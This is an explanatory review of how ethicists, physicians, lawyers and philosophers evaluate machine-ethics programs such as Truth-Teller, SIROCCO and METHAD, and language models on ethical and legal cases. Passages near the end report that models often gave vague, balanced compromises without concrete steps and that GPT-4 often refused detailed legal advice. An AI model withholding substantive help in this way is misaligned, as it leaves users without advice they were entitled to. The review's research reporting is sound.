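McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade the program's texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, focusing on substance and not on awkward wording. In the first part, each ethicist read 20 of the program's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, and two more comparisons written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The ethicists knew that some texts came from people and some from a computer, but not which or how many. They graded each text from 1 to 10 on reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context.

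In the second part, the ethicists read five program texts that compared Victor's case with five others, and graded them as a set. The table shows the mean grades. The paper does not give the grades for the second human text, but they can be estimated from the other figures.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
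| Two human texts together | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Better human text | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Other human text (calculated) | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Five program texts about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The gap between the average program text and the weaker human text was smaller than the gap between the two human texts. Two of the program's 20 texts received higher grades than the weaker human text on all three scales. These results are encouraging, but two human texts are too few to establish a human standard. They also concerned different pairs of cases from the program's texts, so the people may have had easier dilemmas to compare. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both limits and describe the study as formative, meaning it was intended to guide further development. They conclude that the program makes mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as people's.

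Grades rose in the second part, most‌ for sensitivity to context. McLaren and Ashley think this was partly because ethicists could see more easily how the program adapted when one case stayed the same. That is plausible, since a reader of the Josh comparison alone might not realise that the program can also argue both sides. But this part included no texts written by people, so it is unclear whether grades for those would have risen too.

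McLaren and Ashley chart the highest, lowest and mean grade for each text, but they discuss only the means. They do not consider whether the same ethicist always graded most harshly, or whether the graders disagreed more about some dilemmas than others. Disagreement matters because a text that everyone graded 6 has a different problem from one that received both 3s and 9s.

The written comments were more useful than the grades. Several ethicists objected that the program never considered how a dilemma would change if the facts were different. For instance, if Victor asked an experienced colleague to supervise the transaction, the case for a warning would be weaker. The ethicists also tended to question the program's very general matches between reasons. One asked why it had matched enhancing professional status with making a financial gain as two ways of producing benefit. McLaren and Ashley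 suggested that the hierarchy might need a more specific category, such as selfish job benefits, or that people may look for exact matches when they compare dilemmas. They planned to review the comments before developing the next version.

Some of the graders already had ties to the project's approach. Strong's procedure had helped to inspire it, and Matt Keefer worked with Ashley on using cases to teach ethics. Someone who favours casuistry is well qualified to judge whether a comparison is good casuistry, but an ethicist who thinks that moral problems call for general principles might have given lower grades to every text, including those written by humans.

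### How a board gives a code its meaning

For SIROCCO, McLaren turned to the National Society of Professional Engineers, which created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give expert opinions on how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, all licensed engineers. The board has issued more than 650 opinions.

A code of ethics needs such opinions because its provisions are general. It may require engineers to put public safety first without specifying how likely an accident must be before an engineer should go over her employer's head. After studying hundreds of the board's opinions, McLaren and Ashley argued that in some domains it is nearly impossible to define principles precisely enough to deduce the answer to a new case. They proposed that the board instead defines its principles through examples, adding to the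 meaning of a provision each time it explains how that provision applies to particular facts. They call this operationalising a principle, and the word appears in SIROCCO's full name, the System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes.

The board's opinion in Case 90-6 is about the use of a computer-aided design system. NSPE files it under competence, qualifications for work and the signing of plans. An engineer could agree that she should sign only plans she can take responsibility for, and still be unsure what this requires when software has done much of the drafting. The opinion adds to the provision a worked example she can reason from.

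To use SIROCCO, someone first describes a new dilemma in a limited language designed to cover a wide range of engineering cases. A web tool helps different people code cases consistently. The program then retrieves past cases in two stages, comparing both the facts and how they relate to one another. Two cases might both involve an engineer, a client and a safety defect, but in one the engineer hides the defect from the client and in the other the client tells the engineer to hide it. A search for shared terms could treat these cases as equivalent, although the engineer's obligations are different.

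### Scoring SIROCCO against the board

The test of SIROCCO measures how well it predicts which provisions and past cases the board considers relevant to a dilemma. Suppose the board cites four provisions and the program suggests eight, including three of the board's. The program has found 75% of the provisions the board cited, but only 38% of its suggestions match the board's. Both figures matter, because a program that suggested the entire code would find every provision the board cited but would be of no use.

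The Andersons wrote in 2007 that SIROCCO retrieves relevant cases successfully but performed below the level of an ethical review board with the same task. This comparison favors the board, which automatically scores 100% when its own citations are the standard. The gap shows that the program's selections differed from the board's, but not that a competent engineer would have come closer. Other licensed engineers trying to predict the board's citations would probably miss some too, so their results would be a fairer benchmark.

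McLaren and Ashley asked more specifically whether the board's ways of applying its principles contain useful information. They reported in 2000 that a program with this information predicts the relevant provisions and cases more accurately. The result supports their view that engineers can learn something from the examples that is not in the wording of the code, but it is not evidence that the board decided those cases correctly.

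They also found that SIROCCO would sometimes do better to report that it lacked the knowledge to suggest anything, and they added three rules to help it detect such situations. These rules concern gaps in the program's own stock of cases, unlike the Andersons' policy on contested decisions. A close match to an old case doesn't guarantee that experts agree. Abstaining also makes scores harder to interpret, because a program that skips the hardest dilemmas will have a better average on the rest. Its score means little unless its builders also report how many it skipped.

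NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions issued before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code, the law and regulations have changed. An opinion such as Case 63-11, on the recommendation of personnel, may therefore be misleading now even if it was once a good precedent. If a program retrieves it for a modern dilemma, an engineer needs to know its date. A principle learned from a professional body's verdicts could become outdated in the same way, and this would be harder to notice because the principle does not show the cases behind it.

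### What grades and citations can reveal

The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller could praise one part of a text and reject another, which makes grading a good way to find bad reasons behind an acceptable conclusion. An ethicist might agree that both Victor and Terry should tell the truth but object to how the program treats Victor's motives. A count of matching verdicts would not record her objection. Her comments would also give the builders some idea of what to change, such as the hierarchy of reasons.

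The disadvantage is that grades depend heavily on the grader. A 6 for reasonableness has no fixed meaning, and a fluent text may impress an ethicist more than a clumsy one with better reasons, even if she has been told to ignore style. She also sees only the reasons the text contains. If the person who coded Victor's case had left out the client's right to know, the ethicist could notice the omission by reading the short description above the text, but only if she thought of that reason herself.

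The board's opinions are less open to influence by the system's builders, because the board wrote them to resolve questions in its profession, not to test a program. The opinions also give the board's reasons, so comparing a program's citations with the board's shows whether the program picked out the considerations that mattered to the board. If a program reached the board's verdict on a bridge inspection but overlooked public safety, the missing provision would reveal the mistake.

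But the board's citations show only roughly how it reasoned. The board might cite a provision because an engineer violated it, or to explain why she did not. It might cite a past case as a precedent or to distinguish it from the new one. A program can match all of these citations without getting any of the argument right. The comparison also penalises a program for finding a relevant provision that the board overlooked, though an ethicist grading the same output could give it credit. And the board has authority over what NSPE's code means, but it can still be wrong about what engineers ought to do.

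### Why McLaren leaves the decision to people

Both of McLaren's programs help people reason about ethical problems and leave the conclusion to them. McLaren opens his chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), in a book edited by the Andersons, by asking how machines can support or even replace humans in ethical reasoning. McLaren (2006) doubts that replacement is feasible, because no ethical theory has universal support and programmers could make one computable only with simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. The beliefs people bring to ethical decisions also vary widely, are often bound up with religion, and are not fully understood. He therefore considers ethics too ill-defined for a program to deduce the answer, and thinks a program should give people the information they need to reach an answer and argue for it.

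The Andersons reply that ill-defined problems can still be definable, at least in a narrow domain. They add that decisions consistent with earlier ones have merit and would help people who want ethical advice. They also think comparing cases is not enough, because a machine needs a principle to justify its actions and to act correctly in situations nobody anticipated.

Their reply deals fairly well with the lack of an agreed theory, because ethicists with different theories can still agree about the antibiotic patient, and MedEthEx needs only their verdicts. The reply is less convincing about simplification, because MedEthEx reduces the patient's faith to part of his autonomy score.

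McLaren's own programs have this problem too. Somebody had to decide that lawyers owe their clients a high level of trust and that selfish reasons count for less. These are ethical judgements, and they influence the reader even when the output makes no recommendation. McLaren's design gives the reader a chance to correct them. A lawyer who reads the comparison can dismiss the point about Victor's motives and keep the one about trust, but if a program gave her only a verdict, she could not tell how much either point had contributed to it.

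Presenting similar cases and the reasons on each side, without a verdict, works for people who have time to read and think, but a car or robot that acts on its own needs some kind of rule. A health professional using MedEthEx might learn more from two or three such cases than from being told to try again. McLaren planned to use one of his programs as the basis for an ethics tutor, where supplying the verdict would defeat the purpose.

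## METHAD and clinical ethics cases

Hospital ethics committees advise on many problems besides refused treatment, including abortion, consent for children and the withdrawal of life support. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, a prototype medical ethics advisor from the Technical University of Munich that covers this wider range. Like MedEthEx, METHAD learns from judged cases and recommends an action, which McLaren's programs avoid doing. But it learns numerical weights rather than an explicit principle that an ethicist could read and endorse.

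### Twenty answers about a patient

METHAD uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Its developers left out the fourth, justice, because countries and theories differ too much about how to distribute medical resources fairly. A staff member, alone or with the patient, answers up to 20 questions. Some are about how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, how much harm it could do, and how likely each effect is. Others are about how much risk the patient will accept and whether she would prefer a longer life or a better one.

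For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide on a four-level scale and enters whether she is an adult. If her capacity is impaired, METHAD also takes into account how closely an advance directive fits the present decision and how well a surrogate knows her wishes.

The answers go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named nodes joined by weighted links. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, others for principles, and one for the recommendation. One node raises another through a positive link and lowers it through a negative one. The map has 21 nodes and 54 links. Separate nodes for the 20 answers, the three principles and the recommendation would require 24, so the program must combine some answers or leave them out.

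### One patient in the map

At each step, the program adds up the values of the nodes that influence each node, after multiplying each value by the weight of its link. An S-shaped function then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. A recommendation of 0 means strong opposition to the treatment, and 1 means strong support. The team counts 0.5 or more as approval.

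In one of the team's examples, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment with minimal risks. METHAD's support for treating her rises at first because the medical benefit is enormous, then falls as her full decision-making capacity takes effect. The program finally recommends against treatment.

A much smaller map with invented weights shows how this can happen. The benefit of the treatment and the patient's capacity both start at 1. Benefit raises beneficence, capacity raises autonomy, and autonomy raises a node for following her refusal, each with a weight of 0.8. Beneficence affects the recommendation with a weight of +0.6, and following her refusal affects it with a weight of −0.9. The S-shaped function is 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), where x is the weighted total.

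| Step | Beneficence | Autonomy | Follow her refusal | Recommendation to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

Autonomy passes through one more node than beneficence, so its full effect arrives a step later. If the last weight were −0.5 instead of −0.9, the recommendation would settle at 0.62, in favor of treating a competent woman against her will. Her refusal would still count against treatment, but not enough to change that recommendation.

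### Where the verdicts came from

METHAD finds its weights with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the verdicts, combines them and makes occasional random changes. It repeats this until performance is good enough or stops improving.

The METHAD team collected 69 cases from seven published casebooks. They rejected court rulings because judges weigh factors that are irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because they cannot convey enough detail about each patient. To keep local habits from shaping the results, they did not use their own hospital's committee.

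Many of the casebooks suggested solutions, which became the verdicts. Where they did not, ethicists at the Munich institute entered the decision they thought clinical ethics committees would most likely reach. Meier and colleagues do not say how many verdicts came from each source. Because the ethicists were predicting committees' decisions rather than judging the cases themselves, one who thought that committees defer too readily to families would have had to enter verdicts she disagreed with.

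The team also coded the cases, entering the values for each case at the same time as its verdict. If a casebook did not say how likely a treatment was to improve someone's quality of life, they had to estimate it, and knowing the verdict could have influenced the estimate. The article does not report that anyone else coded the cases independently, or that an ethics committee or a group of clinicians judged METHAD's recommendations. Committees contributed only through the published cases.

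*METHAD*, an earlier project description from the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), proposes using situations in which there is a common understanding of what is permissible. The final collection is less cautious and includes abortion and futile treatment, where such an understanding is harder to find.

### How often METHAD matched the verdicts

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits. Because a genetic algorithm depends partly on chance, they trained ten maps for each split and averaged the results. The recommendations differed from the verdicts by an average of 0.11 on training cases and 0.23 on test cases. The table shows how often the recommendation and the verdict fell on the same side of 0.5.

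| Type of case | Cases | Agreement, training | Agreement, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
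| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Meier and colleagues call these results promising for such a small collection. The article does not report how many verdicts favoured the treatment, which makes 75% hard to interpret. If 60% did, a program that always recommended treatment would score 60%. The low score for futile treatment might mean that METHAD learned badly, or that the casebooks resolved similar cases differently, so that no set of weights could match them all.

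MedEthEx had to reproduce every training verdict, but METHAD's weights only have to fit the verdicts closely overall, so it can get unusual cases wrong in order to fit common ones. It did this at first with competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. METHAD's support for treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the verdicts. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, explains that patients in most training cases wanted the beneficial treatment. Autonomy and benefit therefore usually favoured the same action, and the program had too few examples of conflict between them to learn which should prevail.

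The team caught this error by looking at recommendations, and corrected it by adding variations of cases in which autonomy determines the answer. Refusals are METHAD's best category in the published results. That score may be inflated, though, because the team made each variation by changing one value in an existing case. If METHAD trained on a variation and was then tested on the original, the test would have been easy. The team does not report whether it kept variations and originals together when it split the data.

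### What an expert can inspect

METHAD is easier to inspect than most machine learning systems because its nodes have names. An ethicist can see whether capacity raises or lowers autonomy in the map, and by how much. The ethicists on the team helped choose the nodes and links before training, so they reviewed its structure. Meier and colleagues point out that ethicists can also compare the learned weights with their own suggestions, but they do not report the results of such a comparison.

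That comparison would be difficult because few ethicists have a view on whether a link's weight should be −0.5 or −0.9, a difference that reverses the advice in the invented map above. A weight's effect also depends on the other links and on the S-shaped function at each node, so an ethicist would have to run cases through the map to find out what she was approving. METHAD helps by plotting how each recommendation develops, which can show her that a patient's refusal changed the result.

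The published results also come from 30 trained maps. Maps with different weights can give similar recommendations, so approving one map would not mean approving the others. With MedEthEx, an ethicist can read in one sentence that a patient's refusal may be challenged only if it is not fully autonomous, and she can object if she disagrees. METHAD could give the same answers as MedEthEx in every case she tried and still recommend overriding a competent patient in another case where the benefit was slightly larger.

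### What the commentators objected to

The *American Journal of Bioethics* invites other scholars to respond to its main articles. Meier, Hein and colleagues' project website, *METHAD*, lists 26 sets of authors who have commented on the system. Their commentaries are a form of expert review, but the commentators chose their own topics and did not all judge the same recommendations, so their responses cannot provide an agreement rate. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the team's published reply separates criticisms of how the team developed METHAD from the general question of whether anyone should use such a system.

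One criticism is that METHAD leaves out too much of the patient's situation. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, who co-wrote one of the commentaries, says in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* that the program could solve only fairly simple cases. In the team's example, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop her chemotherapy because of its strong side effects, and METHAD recommends continuing because her prognosis is very good. A committee might first ask whether doctors could treat the side effects better, but METHAD can only support or oppose the proposed intervention.

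The team recognises that a missing input can lead to bad advice. Without a question about lost quality of life, for instance, METHAD would recommend a treatment to any consenting patient whose life it would extend, even if it caused a year of excruciating pain. They say designers can add nodes and links, and that larger clinical trials will show which ones are needed. New inputs would help with factors that someone can identify and score, but they would not let the program propose a different plan.

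Other commentators questioned the choice of principles. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compare METHAD with the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model, which takes a person's character and intentions into account. The inputs the Munich team describes do not include motives, so METHAD would treat parents who want to spare their child pain the same as parents who find the hospital visits inconvenient. Meier and colleagues accept that other approaches suit some problems better and say people should use METHAD only where they also consider the four principles appropriate. This limit is fair, but a nurse may not know which approach an urgent case calls for.

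The learned weights depend most directly on who supplies the verdicts. Meier and colleagues concede that even committees' decisions are not morally objective, and say METHAD aims to reproduce the recommendations that committees typically make. They would like to add hundreds of cases, which would probably improve its predictions. But if committees tend to underestimate the quality of life of disabled patients, METHAD would learn to do the same from their additional decisions.

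Klugman also asks what happens in the 25% of cases where METHAD and the ethicists disagree. The team partly addresses this by treating a recommendation close to 0.5 as a sign of a borderline case that needs more scrutiny. But the average error on held-out cases is 0.23, so the ethicists could easily decide against treating a patient even when METHAD's recommendation is 0.7. Meier agrees that clinical use would require much higher agreement.

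The remaining objections are to using any such program at the bedside, and better weights would not answer them. Aurelia Sauerbrei, Nina Hallowell and Angeliki Kerasidou call METHAD "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem" in the title of their commentary on PhilArchive. In a 2026 article, Meier gives a practical reason for trying, which is that committees' work is important but takes a lot of labour and sometimes leaves staff waiting a long time for an answer. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* also acknowledges the appeal for hospitals, since even a small ethics service has to recruit, fund and manage specialised staff.

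The Munich team does not propose letting METHAD act unsupervised, and it wants people to be able to override or appeal the program's advice. In 2022 it suggested using METHAD to train students and to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee. Using it for teaching seems reasonable, because an instructor can challenge a bad recommendation. Patients and relatives are less able to do so, especially if no ethicist is looking at the case. Meier now recommends leaving real decisions to humans for the time being.

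### Expert assessments of language models

Unlike METHAD, language models give reasons in words, though those reasons do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. Meier discusses a test in which other researchers asked ChatGPT about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that would reduce a risk to her and her baby. He agrees with them that the answer handled beneficence and justice well, but finds that it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. He also finds that it implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake was ethically the same as overriding it for the baby's.

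METHAD had also struggled with refusals by competent patients, but the team saw only that a number was too high, whereas Meier could identify the faulty step in ChatGPT's argument. His criticism relies on a contested view, that preventing harm to the baby may sometimes outweigh the woman's refusal. An ethicist who thinks that a competent woman may always refuse surgery would have judged the answer differently.

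In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) had an expert panel evaluate GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases for depth of reasoning, attention to other viewpoints and sensitivity to nuance. For *MedEthicEval* (2025), a test of language models on Chinese medical ethics, five senior medical ethics experts reviewed models' answers and agreed on criteria for scoring them. Their agreement shows that they wanted the same qualities in an answer, but experts who share criteria can still score the same answer differently.

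Two other studies each involved one ethicist. The University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a study in which a physician, an ethicist and a medical student gave five chatbots three clinical scenarios and concluded that the chatbots could not make independent ethical decisions. In *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, a 2025 pilot study, a committee of one clinician and one ethicist oversaw the evaluation. Two raters independently scored GPT-4's advice from 1 to 5 for relevance, succinctness, practicability and clarity.

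The pilot study averaged the two raters' scores unless they differed by more than two points, which led the committee to review the case in detail. This rule can still hide substantial disagreements. If one rater disagreed that the advice was practicable (2) and the other agreed (4), the result would be a neutral 3, which neither had given.

The clearest figures on agreement come from physicians rather than clinical ethicists. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave five physicians 44 yes-or-no questions about patient autonomy. The physicians' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the three language models tested, ChatGPT initially matched the physicians' majority answer on 27 questions and LLaMA on 26. Gemini initially matched it on 22, which was no better than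 chance.

After the researchers revised their prompts, the models matched the majority on 39, 40 and 38 of the 44 questions respectively. But the researchers had used the same 44 questions to develop the new prompts, so these scores don't measure performance on held-out cases. One revision also hinted at the answer. The original question asked whether a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old girl whose teacher had brought her to hospital with a broken elbow, and Gemini answered yes. The new version asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no. The Andersons plan to reword their test questions, which could also hint at the answers.

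Physicians agreed far less in a study of deliberately hard cases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to choose between two medically reasonable recommendations in each of 50 dilemmas. Kappa was only 0.244, and in 24 dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The difference from Mugu and colleagues' result is largely due to the choice of cases. A surgeon who needs a parent's consent for non-urgent surgery faces a fairly settled question, while Chandak and colleagues wrote every dilemma so that each option would sacrifice some value.

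Their study also provides evidence on case coding that the MedEthEx and METHAD teams did not collect. It codes each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral (0) towards each of the four principles, then calculates the equivalent of duty differentials. Eight physicians independently recoded the dilemmas, with two or three on each, and pairs agreed on only 59% of the labels. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought an option affected a principle and another thought it did not. They rarely disagreed about the direction of an effect.

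Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to 12 language models ten times. Each model's answers were highly consistent, even in cases that divided the physicians. Most models' weightings of the four principles fell within the range found among individual physicians, and the models often mentioned values on both sides. But a patient who asked the same model twice would probably get the same recommendation, and could take this as a sign that doctors agree.

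## Legal experts and philosophers reviewing language models case by case

Clinical ethicists who assess language models usually grade advice that the models have already given. Experts can also use cases to work out beforehand what good advice would need, as lawyers have done for requests for legal help and philosophers for moral dilemmas. Because a language model has no list of clauses like MedEthEx's to inspect, these experts have reviewed types of answer, considerations and reasoning instead.

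### What a chatbot should tell someone with a legal problem

In August 2023, Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven online workshops with 20 legal experts, which they describe in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (2024). The experts were 12 attorneys, four law teachers, three law students and a legal researcher, nearly all in the US. The team collected 33 cases, some from a Reddit forum for legal questions and some from legal practice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what the company's legal strategy should cover. In another, someone who was given a lie detector test by police asks whether a court would admit the results.

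Each workshop used 20 of the cases and seven types of response, ranging from a content warning to a recommended action. Each expert spent 10 to 15 minutes on two to four cases of her choice, picking the responses she thought appropriate or writing her own, and noting what had influenced her. The group then discussed these choices for about half an hour. The researchers coded the notes and transcripts and identified 25 considerations.

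| Group | Considerations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User | 9 | Location, legal knowledge, reliability of the account |
| Question | 9 | Existing contracts, what is at stake, criminal or civil law |
| AI system | 5 | Accuracy, confidentiality, accountability |
| Impact | 2 | Effects on the user, effects on others |

The paper's text counts only eight considerations about the user, because it treats membership of a vulnerable group as part of identity.

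The experts agreed more about what matters than about how a model should respond. Few chose to have the model recommend an action. None chose the content warning, though some resisted any use of language models for legal questions. Experts who used AI more were more willing to accept detailed, tailored answers.

Most experts accepted models giving legal information but not legal opinions, and they debated where information becomes opinion. For example, telling a user that drunk driving is illegal in Washington is information, while telling him that he may have broken that law by falling asleep drunk in a parked car is opinion. Many experts liked the idea of a model that asks follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. One objected that a system that narrows down the facts and applies rules to them is already becoming the user's lawyer. Others worried about eliciting private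 details, because a court could order the AI company to hand over the conversation.

The votes cannot show how divided the experts were about any particular case. Twenty people judging two to four cases each would produce between 40 and 80 judgements, so only one or two experts judged the average case. An expert may have favoured refusal because they chose a case about a crime rather than one about a lease.

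The written results preserve minority views better, because Cheong and colleagues attribute opinions to numbered participants. For example, the results show that only one expert was optimistic about preventing false legal information. The list of considerations includes legal knowledge, even though the paper cites just two experts for it. But Cheong and colleagues also propose general principles for legal chatbots, such as not pretending to be human, and for these they select the most prominent and frequent ideas, so an unusual principle could be left out.

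The 25 considerations are more like MedEthEx's duties than its learned principle. They suggest what a model should take into account but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how a user's age or the risk of prison should change its answer. An expert could accept every consideration and still not know whether a model should answer the question about the lie detector. The experts supplied the content of the list, but the researchers do not report asking them to check or endorse the finished version.

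### From considerations to precedents

The same research team proposed a further use for such considerations. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a collection of judged cases that a language model could use as precedents, much as SIROCCO retrieves an engineering board's past opinions. It mentions six workshops and five types of response, while the later paper reports seven of each, but both seem to describe the same 20 experts.

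The process starts with real questions, in which experts identify the considerations that matter. A language model then writes variations of each case that differ in one consideration. In three variations of the mobile game company case, advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or share what they collect with the company. Finally, members of the public rate five possible responses to each case for appropriateness and likely harm, and correct any variations that make no sense.

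These ratings could provide information that the workshops did not. If people accepted specific advice in the first variation but not in the third, data sharing would be a reason to change the response. Feng and colleagues propose this approach but report no results from public raters.

Under the proposal, experts say what matters and the public judges the answers, whereas in machine ethics the ethicists usually supply the verdicts. This arrangement makes sense for questions of value, such as how bluntly a model should discuss a divorce. It is riskier for questions of law, because raters who have never heard of children's privacy law may give high ratings to advice that omits it, and may outvote a lawyer who notices the omission. The proposal mentions tools for recording raters' uncertainty and letting communities vote, but it does not specify what a precedent should record when raters are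 split.

Both papers come from a time when GPT-4 was new and often refused to give detailed legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models released since 2023 and argues that developers have changed popular models to refuse such requests less often. Attorneys who read a sample of the conversations found that models sometimes gave dangerous advice and did not reliably ask for relevant facts, as many of the 2023 experts wanted them to do.

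*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that case-based guidance is appealing because people may agree about particular cases even when they cannot agree on broad principles. The Andersons rely on the same hope. The paper's author has since begun working with the case repository team. In *PolicyPad* (2025), 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts worked in groups to draft policies for language models and try them on scenarios. They could revise the wording themselves instead of leaving researchers to extract a policy from their discussion.

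### Philosophers' criteria for moral reasoning

A model can give acceptable advice for bad reasons, and comparing verdicts would not reveal this. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, 34 of them with doctorates, to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios the model advises a person, such as someone who wonders whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal. In others it acts on its own, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

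For each scenario, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert could add or edit criteria, and the research team then reviewed the result. The finished set has 23,018 criteria. A second expert can add a consideration that the first missed but can also remove an unusual one, and the final list merges their views without showing where they differed.

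The project tested how consistently people could apply the criteria. Two experts independently graded responses from three models to 100 scenarios, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. This is good agreement on whether a response met a criterion, but it does not show that the experts would have written the same criteria. An automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, did the rest of the grading. Its lowest accuracy score against the experts for any group of responses was 76 out of 100.

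Another test checked whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. Two groups of experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 scenarios, arguing for opposite conclusions. Their essays scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which is not a significant difference. This gives the criteria an advantage over the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, in which a model that sided with a minority of ethicists would lose marks however well it reasoned. Chiu and colleagues also wrote separate criteria for 150 scenarios under five moral theories, so a Kantian answer and a utilitarian one did not have to meet the same standard.

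The main results concern the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers, or summaries of it where companies did not release the original.

| What the criteria assess | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% |
| Integrating considerations logically | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% |

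These averages come from the paper's table, but its text gives lower figures, including 41.5% for logic. The models' scores were almost unrelated to their results on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

The high score for harmlessness is weak evidence of good advice, because a response can avoid bad advice by giving hardly any. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 82.5% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 32.3% of those for helpfulness, and the researchers found that it often recommended a balanced compromise without concrete steps. The experts' essays also fell far short of full marks, so a model that misses many of the criteria does not necessarily reason worse than a philosopher.

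### Were the criteria too specific?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates language models. They asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 scenarios, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. An answer can leave out a consideration that the model would have named if asked for a full list.

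Their second argument concerns the wording of the benchmark's criteria. The benchmark's own instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced its proposals. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

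The increase shows that wording matters a great deal, but not that the new wording is better. For example, a criterion might require an answer to explain that a polite lie about a friend's cooking may lead her to serve the same meal again. If the new version only requires the answer to consider the effects of lying, almost any response will pass. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perhaps small models reason well about these scenarios, as Zhu and Lazar suggest, but the criteria may also have become so easy that they no longer distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. The philosophers who wrote the original criteria would be the right people to judge whether the new versions still test for the same things.

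The rule about generality also works against minority views. If only one philosopher in ten would raise a consideration, most good answers will leave it out, so it fails the rule even if it is correct. A benchmark could keep such considerations as optional criteria that earn credit when included, with no penalty for leaving them out.

Lists written by models could also help an ethicist training GenEth find features she had forgotten to mention. In a sample of 100 scenarios chosen to favour the human lists, 11 models produced 5,748 points that the philosophers had not listed, while the philosophers listed 2,542 that the models had missed. Many of the models' additions were about framing or practical steps, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some may not count as moral considerations. But others concerned deception, dignity and shame.

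### Correcting what a program extracts

The workshops and the benchmark produced considerations and criteria, not general rules. According to *Position* (2026), only a few benchmarks test whether language models can apply moral principles, and their results are hard to compare because the norms are constructed separately for each one.

In three 2026 legal studies, experts check facts, issues or reasons extracted from court cases, rather than principles. For *LexPilot* (2026), two legal experts each spent 49 hours on work that included replacing wrongly extracted facts from Chinese civil judgments. METHAD's developers do not report this kind of check on their case coding. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), an expert assessed passages from European human rights cases that two computer techniques and another expert had selected as reasons for the outcome.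 As the title indicates, the techniques did not satisfy the experts. The other expert's selection provided a human standard for comparison, as the human-written texts did for Truth-Teller.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two tax-law experts checked what a language model had extracted from 50 judgments. They first discussed other judgments and agreed on what counts as a legal issue. This preparation makes their scores easier to compare, but it also settles some disagreements before scoring, so those disagreements aren't counted.

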